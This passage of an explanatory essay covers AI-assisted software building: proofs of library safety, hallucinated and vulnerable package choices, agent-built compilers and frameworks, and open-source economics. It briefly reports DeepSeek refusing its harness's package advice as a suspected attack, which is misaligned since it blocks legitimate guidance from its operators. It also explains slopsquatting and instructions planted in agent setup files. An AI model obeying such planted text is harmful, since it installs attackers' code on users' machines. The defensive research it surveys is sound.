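On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published the largest application of these methods to existing components. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In some cases it had to fix a bug before the proof would work. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Formal verification on this scale used to be impractical. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system.

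All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library has at least one small test program that passes these inputs to some of its functions. Claude turned these tests into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such programs and inputs of up to 64 MB. Within those limits, the test program always ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size.

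The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't require trusting the compiler. But they apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, and the same source code compiles to different machine code for other kinds of processors. The test programs also do only one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when several parts of a program use a library simultaneously.

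The main limitation for somebody building a program on one of these libraries is that the proofs cover only the way the test program uses it. There are about two starting points per library, and a new program may call other functions, or the same functions in a different order. Suppose a test program opens a file, reads it and closes it. A proof that this never crashes doesn't show what happens if a program tries to read the file after closing it. *Function Contracts and Beyond* similarly points out that proofs of separate modules don't by themselves show that the library's functions work together in all the ways its users need.

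Some functions are safe only if their callers do something first. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) gives the example of `read_u32`, a helper function in an AI-written operating system that reads four bytes without checking that four are available. This isn't a bug if every caller checks first. A verifier can examine all the callers in a finished program, but a library's future callers don't exist yet. The library therefore needs a contract that states the requirement, and each new program that uses the function has to meet it.

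The 123 proofs also show only that the code doesn't crash, not that it gives the right answer. They would still hold if a spreadsheet library read every amount from the wrong column. They wouldn't rule out the email that reported €125,000 instead of €1,250 either, because the program that sent it ended normally.

### The software underneath a proof

A proof about a program also depends on the software that checks the proof and the software that runs the program. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug in the widely used proof checker Lean. Researchers at the security company used the bug to make Lean accept a short, fake proof of the theorem. Claude's genuine formal proof is 13 million lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Its discovery doesn't mean that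 earlier proofs are wrong, because the bug invalidates only proofs that exploit it, deliberately or by accident.

A verified program can still rely on unverified components when it runs. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that its developers had written and verified in Lean. According to an extract on jmason.ie (2026), the fuzzing covered 105 million runs and found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs outside the code that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for its data. It was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run, so it could also affect verified programs unrelated to compression.

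## Packages that do not exist, are vulnerable or are malicious

People who test a program or prove it correct usually assume that it runs with the packages its author intended. A model that chooses packages can break this assumption by naming one that doesn't exist or picking a version with a known security flaw. Such mistakes are dangerous because installed code can usually read the same files and passwords as the person who runs it.

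### How an invented name becomes an attack

Suppose an assistant writes the sales program and tells the owner to install a package for looking up exchange rates, but the package does not exist. This is called a package hallucination. It normally does no harm, because the install command fails.

But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the same command succeeds and downloads the attacker's code. Some packages run code during installation, so the attacker could copy the firm's passwords before the program runs.

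An attacker can find suitable names by asking popular models thousands of programming questions and collecting the suggested packages that don't exist. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word in April 2025. It comes from typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular names and wait for typing errors. Slopsquatting works only if models suggest the same invented name to other users.

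### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Of the 205,474 different names the models invented, 81% were each produced by only one model.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. About half the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries and counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model answered.

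| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Refusals and answers without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mentions but the lowest by answers, mainly because it often gave no code. All five models, including the open DeepSeek V3.2, have rates close to those of the commercial models of 2024. Churilov tested no small open models, so this doesn't show that open models in general have caught up. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

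Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, partly because they counted some correct code as hallucinated. For example, Python programmers install an image library called Pillow but import it as PIL. A checker that looks for a package called PIL can wrongly flag a correct import as invented.

The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the data, but they account for about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered a few of them could therefore reach users of four AI companies. Attackers cannot register some of them, because PyPI prohibits certain names and four of the JavaScript names are in a part of npm reserved for one organisation.

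*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found, more reassuringly, that newer models mostly made one-off errors instead of repeating the same invented name. It used different models and took its prompts from real chatbot conversations, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

The rate also depends heavily on the question. In Churilov's data, 2–3% of package mentions were invented in answers to the Stack Overflow questions, and about 5% in answers to questions written by a model. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench and found almost no invented packages after allowing for cases like Pillow. They conclude that slopsquatting is a rare risk in ordinary work. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested a small Llama model that runs on a personal computer. After a retry, it still recommended a suspect package on 0–10% of routine tasks and on 40–73% of prompts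 designed to make it do so.

### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers because the list of names shared by all five models went online by mistake on 30 April 2026. During the roughly six months it stayed there, somebody registered 1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group.

Publishing the list had no visible effect, but the test could reliably have detected only a rise from about 1% to 10.5% or more. Few attackers may have known about the list, since its archive had been downloaded only 20 times.

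Researchers and defenders sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them, so a registration isn't necessarily an attack. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third described it as a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that attackers had used for malware. npm has put harmless placeholders under 13 of them, which blocks new attacks. The other ten were Python packages that no longer exist. If PyPI lets someone register those names again, users who follow a model's suggestion may install new malware.

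### What changes when an agent can look packages up

Churilov tested single answers from models without tools, so these rates don't directly apply to coding agents. An agent can search the registry before it chooses a package. If it tries to install one that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can look for a real one, so agents' finished programs probably contain fewer invented packages than single answers do.

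However, once an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds, and the agent may run the attacker's code without anyone reading the command. A test of single answers can't show how often agents correct an invented name or how often they would install a malicious package registered under such a name. Measuring the danger would require counting both in complete runs, which none of these experiments did.

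Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, studied how agents choose packages by giving 60 tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode. For Python and JavaScript, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest release from the registry. For Java, Opus looked up the package information in 24 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek did so in 14 and wrote many version numbers from memory. The tasks involved the most downloaded packages, whose names models are unlikely to get wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about invented names.

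### Real packages with known flaws

A real package can also be dangerous if the agent picks an old version. When researchers find a security flaw, a public database usually lists the affected versions, and anyone can look up how to attack them. Old versions also cause some of the broken calls described earlier.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow and asked for a version number beside every imported library. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the answers included at least one version with a known security flaw. For each model, at least 72% of these flaws were public before its training data ended. The models tended to choose the same popular releases. Version 2.31.0 made up 75% of the version numbers they gave for requests, a Python library that fetches web pages.

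These figures are much higher than a typical project would see, because the researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw and the models had to give version numbers from memory. If a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026 and counted its flaws too. This probably explains why the most common vulnerable version was Django 6.0.1, which is newer than most of the models' training data. But GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of its imports and still had a flaw in 46.2% of its answers, so the assumption can't explain most of the result.

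When the prompt asked for a separate file listing the dependencies, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6% of them. For the rest, a package manager would normally install the newest compatible release.

The rate is much lower in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and people. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version already known to be vulnerable 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of the people's.

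The agents' pull requests introduced 924 vulnerable versions and fixed 826, while people's introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. This is weak evidence that agents are worse at the same job, because the two groups were probably doing different kinds of work. People's pull requests added or updated about six dependencies each, and agents' only about one. But the agents' vulnerable versions were harder to fix, with 37% requiring a new major version, which is likely to break existing code, compared with 13% of people's.

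Sharma and colleagues instead measured whether agents chose the latest release. Opus chose an older one in 29% of the runs where it added the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39%. The older releases were not necessarily vulnerable. Both agents always chose an older release for GitHub Actions, because it has no command that looks up the latest version. Some choices were deliberate, such as when a project had to run on an old version of Java.

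### One flaw in most of the web

A flaw in a popular component can affect all its users at once. About 70% of websites use the web language PHP, which Krueger would have counted as a reused component. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the bugs remained unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, security researchers at Calif used AI to help develop a working attack. Ferreira (2026) also reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers already knew about the problem.

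Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Administrators around the world then hurried to update their servers, and Whittaker reports that they largely averted a wave of mass hacking. However, many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) describes another flaw that reopened the same route of attack in November.

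The PHP flaws weaken the argument that popular components are safe because many people inspect them. Millions of people used PHP, but few were looking for flaws in its code. The argument that users share the work of repairs is stronger, because one set of fixes was enough for everyone who installed it.

Custom code avoids this kind of shared failure but has its own flaws. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found security weaknesses in 12–65% of code samples from language models, depending on the model and task. Nesbitt also pointed out that code written for one project has no other users to find such weaknesses.

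Suppose 1,000 firms use the same component, which has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. Usually no firm is affected, but occasionally all 1,000 are. If each firm instead has its own version, with an independent 1% chance of a flaw, about ten firms will have one. The expected number of affected firms is ten in both cases, but a flaw in the shared component could cause a worldwide emergency, while the few firms with flaws in their own versions may never discover them.

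The chances are unlikely to be equal. Attackers gain more from studying a shared component, but its maintainers also receive more bug reports. Custom code may not fail independently either, because models could repeat the same mistake in code for many firms. Avoiding a shared component improves security most clearly when the replacement is small and simple enough to check thoroughly, which a replacement for PHP would not be.

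### Keeping invented names out

Asking a model to check its own answer helps only a little. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they mentioned. The rate fell to 19.0% when they reviewed and revised their answers, and to 11.5% when a search supplied relevant package information. One method that changes how the model chooses its words raised the rate to 32.3%. These rates are far above Churilov's because some of the models were very small.

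Developers can also retrain a model on examples without invented packages. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this lowered the rate to 2.66% for one model in earlier work, but retraining can make a model worse at writing code in general.

Liu and colleagues instead built PackMonitor, which prevents a model from writing a package name in an install command unless the name is on a given list. A language model writes text in short pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. When the model starts an install command, PackMonitor blocks every piece that can't lead to a listed name. For example, a model might start to write "google-protobuf", which isn't a valid Python package. PackMonitor lets it continue only towards a listed name and stop only when that name is complete.

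Restricting the model to package names on a list reduced the rate of nonexistent packages to zero for all five models tested and added 0.05–0.3 seconds per answer. The method needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, which users of commercial models often don't have. It also guarantees only that the name is on the list, so the model can still choose the wrong package.

A registry check in the harness works with any model. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, inspects each change to a project's dependency list before the agent can save it. If a package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and prompts the agent to choose a real one. In one test, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up. The agent attempted the change, but YUL blocked it.

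### Recognising a malicious package

Checking that a package exists can't stop an attacker who has already registered the name. Hillah and colleagues also check a package's age, number of releases and description. In a test with unusual libraries, these extra checks raised ten warnings that a registry check had missed. All ten concerned the same two packages, and the researchers don't claim that either is malicious.

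Raj and Sahu report that 90 of the 179 suspect recommendations in their experiment were packages that already existed on PyPI. That count probably exaggerates the problem, because at least 54 of the 90 involve names such as PIL, which programmers correctly use to import libraries that have a different name on PyPI. In those cases, the model may have written correct code.

Some tools block any package listed in a malware database, but they miss new malware until somebody reports it. A list of approved packages is stricter because it excludes every unreviewed package. PackMonitor can use such a list instead of the whole registry. However, somebody has to maintain the list, and an agent can't use a suitable new package until a reviewer approves it. Singla and colleagues plan to test how well agents follow approved lists, but they haven't published results.

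Attackers can also hide instructions in setup guides or add-on files for agents, so that an agent installs a package the attackers chose. Sharma and colleagues cite a tool that blocks misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted and known-vulnerable packages. It caught 10 of 11 simulated attacks.

### Choosing a safe version

Telling a model to avoid vulnerable versions hardly helps. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the instruction lowered the share of answers with a known flaw by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. The researchers then gave the models a specific version to use for each library, usually the newest one without a known flaw. This reduced the share to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Some flaws remained because about 9% of the libraries had no version without a known flaw, and because the models added libraries that weren't on the list.

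YUL requires the latest release instead. When an agent chooses an older one, YUL blocks the change and names the version to use. Agents running Opus then switched to the latest release in 39 of 42 cases, and those running DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's message as a possible attack because the recommended versions were newer than its training data. In two runs, DeepSeek refused to follow the advice.

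The latest release isn't always the safest, though. The poisoned versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 were new releases of a real package, so a rule that always requires the latest version could have made an agent install one. Some projects wait several days before updating, which gives other people time to discover malware. Pinning a dependency to one version also protects a project from later poisoned releases, but it keeps any flaw already in that version. Delay can also be harmful, because attacks on PHP had begun before the fixes came out, and waiting several more days to update would have left a server exposed.

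## Agents at work in public repositories and large projects

Researchers designed most of the tasks in which they have watched agents choose packages. Public repositories show what agents do in ordinary projects, because developers usually propose changes to a shared project through pull requests, which its maintainers can merge (accept) or reject.

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Devin, had written for 1,832 projects on GitHub. They counted the new lines that import a library and the new entries in the files that list a project's dependencies. The first three columns below give percentages of pull requests, and the last gives the percentage of new dependencies that came with a version number or range:

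| Language | Imported any library | Imported an outside library | Added a dependency | Dependencies with a version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 40.0 | 38.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 |
| Python | 37.8 | 26.6 | 2.8 | 82.5 |
| Go | 12.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| C# | 45.5 | 37.2 | 6.1 | 46.9 |
| All four | 29.5 | 21.8 | 1.3 | 75.0 |

An agent can import a library without adding a dependency if the library comes with the language or the project already depends on it. For example, if the sales program already uses matplotlib, an agent that adds a second chart in a new file writes another import line but does not change the dependency list.

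Agents rarely imported anything in Go, which has a strong standard library and whose programmers tend to avoid outside packages. Because 38% of the pull requests were in Go, this lowers the overall figure. In the other three languages together, 39.7% of pull requests imported a library. That figure still understates library use, because an agent that calls pandas in a file that already imports it adds no import line.

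The count of new dependencies may also be too low. Only nine of the 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests added any, and those nine added an average of more than ten each, which looks like agents setting up new projects. Adding a single package to an existing project is common in JavaScript, so it would be odd if agents almost never did it. Twist and Zhang searched for text patterns in partial files and acknowledge that this may miss some cases.

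They also had no human baseline. They cite research in which programmers commonly added dependencies in TypeScript and Python, but didn't count people's pull requests in the same way. The 1.3% could mean that agents are cautious, that they have trouble installing packages, or that they mostly got small jobs in mature projects that already had the packages they needed.

The 75% figure has the same problem. Twist and Zhang contrast it with an earlier finding that chat models mentioned a version in about 9% of conversations about libraries, but they accept that the two aren't directly comparable. A dependency file, unlike a conversation, normally has a place for a version. A specified version can also have a known security flaw.

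The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, whereas each model in the earlier experiment by Twist and colleagues used fewer than 40. Twist and Zhang suggest that more context and autonomy lead to broader choices. A simpler explanation is that people had already chosen most of the libraries, since an agent working on a React website will import React regardless of which library it would otherwise use.

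Maintainers were less likely to merge pull requests that imported a library. Twist and Zhang report a gap of 6 to 11 percentage points, but their table shows that this is the gap with all pull requests. The gap is 10 to 18 points when the comparison is with pull requests in the same language that imported nothing. Changes that need a new import are probably larger on average, so maintainers may have been reacting to the size of the changes rather than to the libraries.

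### More code than releases

A merged change still has to reach users, usually in a release (a published version of the software). *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using records of when they used AI tools. It compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers, before and after the change. Autocomplete raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total rise to 140%, and agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%.

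The gains shrank as the work got closer to users. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that lines of code rose by 741% but pull requests by only 65%. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, though LeadDev puts the increase in releases at 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by a weak link, meaning that people still do part of the work and the whole process can't go much faster than they do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all, and a very high one that they are nearly interchangeable. If AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight, which is only an illustration, the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

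output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A and H both start at 1, so output is 1. Raising A to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. If H stays at 1, no amount of AI effort could raise output by more than 26%.

Integration is a plausible bottleneck. Dividing the reported increase in lines of code by the increase in pull requests suggests that the average pull request now contains about five times as many lines, all of which somebody should review and fit into the rest of the program. But the data don't record what people did between writing code and releasing it, so they can't be used to distinguish the effect of integration from that of review, testing or decisions that a feature wasn't worth releasing. A project with monthly releases could also put three times as many changes into each one without releasing more often.

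Counts of commits and releases also can't distinguish new glue code from new code that rewrote something a library already offered. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. This suggests a limit that better integration wouldn't remove, because people have only so much time for apps.

### A C compiler with no dependencies

Individual projects show more clearly which parts agents wrote and which already existed. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes an experiment where agents wrote nearly everything from scratch. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It has 100,000 lines of Rust and uses no library except Rust's standard library.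 The agents had no internet access.

The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as SQLite, Redis and FFmpeg. It is much larger than most of the programs that single agents failed to rebuild in ProgramBench. But Carlini's agents could see their test results, and he spent far more on them. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in fees.

Carlini mainly reused existing compiler test suites to check the agents' work. The agents fixed one failing test after another until 99% passed. They got stuck compiling Linux because it is one huge program, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work.

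Carlini solved this with GCC, an established free compiler. A script compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the system worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. If the new compiler had mistranslated one file out of 1,000, halving the suspects each time would find it in about ten rounds. Each agent could then work on a different bug. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents needed a further search to find those.

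The finished compiler also depends partly on GCC. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on ordinary PCs, and Claude's version was over 60 kilobytes when the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Its own assembler and linker, which complete the conversion of code into a runnable file, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration. GCC produces more efficient programs than Claude's compiler does, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.

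By the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked, and Carlini couldn't fix several of the faults despite trying hard. He had also noticed that language models often write functions that already exist in the same project, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that agents are taking over rewriting and translation, while design and stewardship become more important. A C compiler is an unusually favourable case for agents because the language has a published standard and decades of tests. The $20,000 doesn't include the work behind that standard and those tests, or Carlini's own time, most of which he spent on tests and the rest of the agents' environment.

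### A browser "from scratch"

A few weeks earlier, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had set hundreds of agents to work on a web browser called FastRender. According to Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, planning agents divided up the job, workers wrote the code, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The agents wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At Carlini's average price of about $9 per million tokens, one trillion would cost over $9 million, though Cursor may have paid much less.

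Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, calls it a browser built from scratch. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter went through its dependencies and found several large libraries. Three of them do the low-level work of drawing, and the commenter thought it reasonable to use those:

- Skia draws shapes and text.
- HarfBuzz chooses and positions the letter forms.
- wgpu passes work to the graphics processor.

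The other two handle tasks that many people would consider part of a browser's own job. html5ever reads a page's HTML, and taffy works out where to put the boxes in two common kinds of page layout. The project included its own copy of taffy with minor changes, so it both adapted and imported existing code. The commenter considered taffy a solid choice but also the best evidence for anyone who disputes the "from scratch" label.

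Another commenter, pavlov, went further and dismissed the browser as a non-functional wrapper for Servo, an existing browser engine. The accusation has some basis, because html5ever comes from the Servo project. But html5ever reads HTML, which is only one of an engine's jobs, and Willison tried FastRender and took screenshots of it, so it worked at least partly. Neither commenter measured how much of the browser's work the borrowed parts do.

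The dispute would matter less if there were a good test of the result. A judge agent can declare a browser finished without verifying that it displays pages correctly. Line count isn't a good test either, because a browser that reused more existing code would have fewer lines.

### Next.js on top of another tool

Cloudflare's remake of Next.js, by contrast, had a very good set of tests and reused a great deal of existing code. Cloudflare runs websites for other companies and wanted those built with Next.js to run more easily on its own platform. In February 2026, one of its engineering managers directed Claude in writing the remake, called vinext. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that vinext covered 94% of the Next.js API after a week and cost about $1,100 in model fees.

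Faulkner writes that they rebuilt the framework "from scratch", but he also describes what they reused. vinext runs on Vite, a build tool that turns a developer's source files into the files a browser loads. An existing Vite add-on supplied support for a difficult feature called React Server Components, and Faulkner says having to build that himself would have been a dealbreaker. Claude's new code makes Vite accept programs written for Next.js, so much of it is glue code, though it is large and complicated.

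The team ported some of its tests directly from the Next.js repository, which contains thousands of them. These gave the agents a specification they could check by machine. Claude had also learned the framework well from years of public documentation and forum answers. Faulkner thinks the project wouldn't have gone nearly as well without the documentation, the tests or Vite.

These tests missed serious faults. In vinext's first week, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported seven vulnerabilities in it, and the security firm Hacktron found 24, according to *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026). One vulnerability leaked login sessions between requests, so a visitor could have received another visitor's session. The test suite was written for Next.js and checks for mistakes that its developers thought of, but a new implementation can contain others.

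The one-week figure describes a prototype. At launch vinext couldn't generate fixed pages in advance, which many sites need, and Faulkner warned that it was experimental. *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* notes that about 20 weeks passed before the first beta version. Bleasel reports that Cloudflare has since released version 1.0 and uses agents to follow changes to Next.js every day. The $1,100 doesn't cover this continuing cost. Cloudflare now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js programs on its platform.

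Faulkner concludes more broadly that many layers of software exist only because people can't keep a whole system in their heads, and that AI will make some of these layers unnecessary. vinext is weak evidence for this because it replaced one company's build tool with another shared tool, and developers who use it still write their programs for the Next.js layer.

### Old factoring software on new chips

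The RSA factoring records of September 2026 are a clearer case of adapting. RSA encryption relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. Researchers test how hard this is by factoring published challenge numbers. SciTechDaily reported that the team that held the previous record had used CADO-NFS, free software from the French research institute INRIA.

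Eric Lu of Cognition, the company that makes Devin, broke that record by factoring RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Lu jokingly credited "good old pencil and paper" in the announcement, and Hall set out to find the real method in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* In the headline of a report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo credits AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs). Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude and idle GPUs, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

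Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The new part was the GPU code. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means roughly 1,100 GPUs ran around the clock.

In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Lu estimated that his calculation took 13.5 GPU-years, worth about $400,000 at market prices. At the same rate, Weis's calculation would have cost almost $900,000. Lu added that the real extra cost was nothing, because he used spare capacity that nobody could have used for anything else. A commenter objected that modern chips draw more power when working than when idle, so somebody paid for the electricity and cooling.

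Anyone can check the answer without looking at the software, because Weis (2026) published both factors in *RSA-896*, and multiplying them gives the original number. The last three digits can be checked by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.

This check is far better than any set of tests for a compiler or a web framework, because no wrong answer can pass it. But it doesn't measure the quality of the adapted code. The published factors would be correct even if the software had crashed twenty times along the way or could never factor another number. The records also don't show that ordinary encryption is broken, since current practice requires keys of at least 2,048 bits, which Ivezic considers still out of reach for conventional computers.

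### What happens to open source

Most of what these agents reused was open source, meaning its owners publish the code and let others copy and change it. They also publish their tests, and vinext showed that a competitor can use those tests to rebuild a product. Bleasel writes that the drawing-software company tldraw proposed moving its tests to a private repository for this reason, although its founder later said the proposal was mostly a joke. Malte Ubl of Vercel calls such a rebuild a "slop fork". A fork is normally a copy of a project that somebody else develops further, but a slop fork reproduces what the software does without copying its code.

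Licences offer little protection against this, because they cover code and not behaviour. The best test so far is chardet, a Python library that works out how a text file encodes its characters. In March 2026 its maintainer rewrote it with Claude and moved it from a licence that requires anyone distributing a modified version to share the changes to one that doesn't. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that this wasn't a clean-room implementation, which must be written by people who have never seen the old code. Richard Fontana, an open-source lawyer, saw no basis for keeping the old licence. No court has ruled on the dispute.

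The economics paper *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) describes another threat to open source, from agents that use existing libraries instead of rebuilding them. In vibe coding, a person tells an agent what to build and the agent selects and combines the components, so the person may never read a library's documentation, report a bug or have any other contact with its maintainers. Many maintainers earn their income or reputation through this contact.

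In the paper's model, agents have two opposing effects. They make it easier to build on existing libraries, which leads to more software, but they also reduce what maintainers get back, so fewer people find it worthwhile to create and share a library. Suppose a library costs €10,000 a year to maintain and brings in €1 from each of 12,000 people who visit its website. If 30% of them have an agent read the site instead, the income falls to €8,400 and the maintainer may give up, even though as many programs as before use the library. When maintainers can earn only from direct contact with users, the model predicts fewer and worse libraries, leaving users worse off despite the higher productivity.

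The result depends heavily on that condition. A maintainer who is paid in another way, for instance by a company that needs the library, may gain when agents use it more.

Bleasel argues that the code was never what made open source valuable. Next.js has a licence that lets anyone copy it, so Cloudflare could have done so at any time. He names five other sources of value:

- People can read the code, which gives them reason to trust it.
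- They can repair it themselves.
- A community forms around it.
- The makers often sell a hosted version, which saves customers from running it.
- The maintainers have spent years on the problem.

Recent purchases support the last point. Anthropic bought Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript, although Bun had no revenue and its code was free to copy. OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes free tools for Python. Bleasel concludes that both companies were paying for the people who built the tools.

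He points out that agents can now set up a free program for a user, which should reduce demand for paid hosting. Yet AI tools create over 60% of new databases at Supabase, an open-source company that sells hosting. Agents also make the freedom to repair code more useful, because people who can't program can ask an agent to change their copy.

Some projects have responded by withdrawing. The scheduling company Cal.com closed its code in April 2026, leaving a smaller free version. It gave security as the reason, arguing that AI tools can search public code for flaws, so its decision isn't direct evidence that companies fear being copied. Discourse, which makes forum software, publicly disagreed and kept its code open. Bleasel also mentions a growing list of maintainers who no longer accept any pull requests.

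Bleasel's argument and the economic model have more in common than their titles suggest. Both place the value in contact between users and maintainers, and in the model, agents reduce that contact. Bleasel's examples are mostly companies with a hosted service to sell or a team that a larger company wanted to hire, so we can't learn much from them about a volunteer with a small library like Lawson's blob-util, who has neither. Twist and Zhang's figures point to a further problem for such a volunteer. If agents mainly import what a project already uses and rarely add new dependencies, it may be hard to get the first users for even a good new library.
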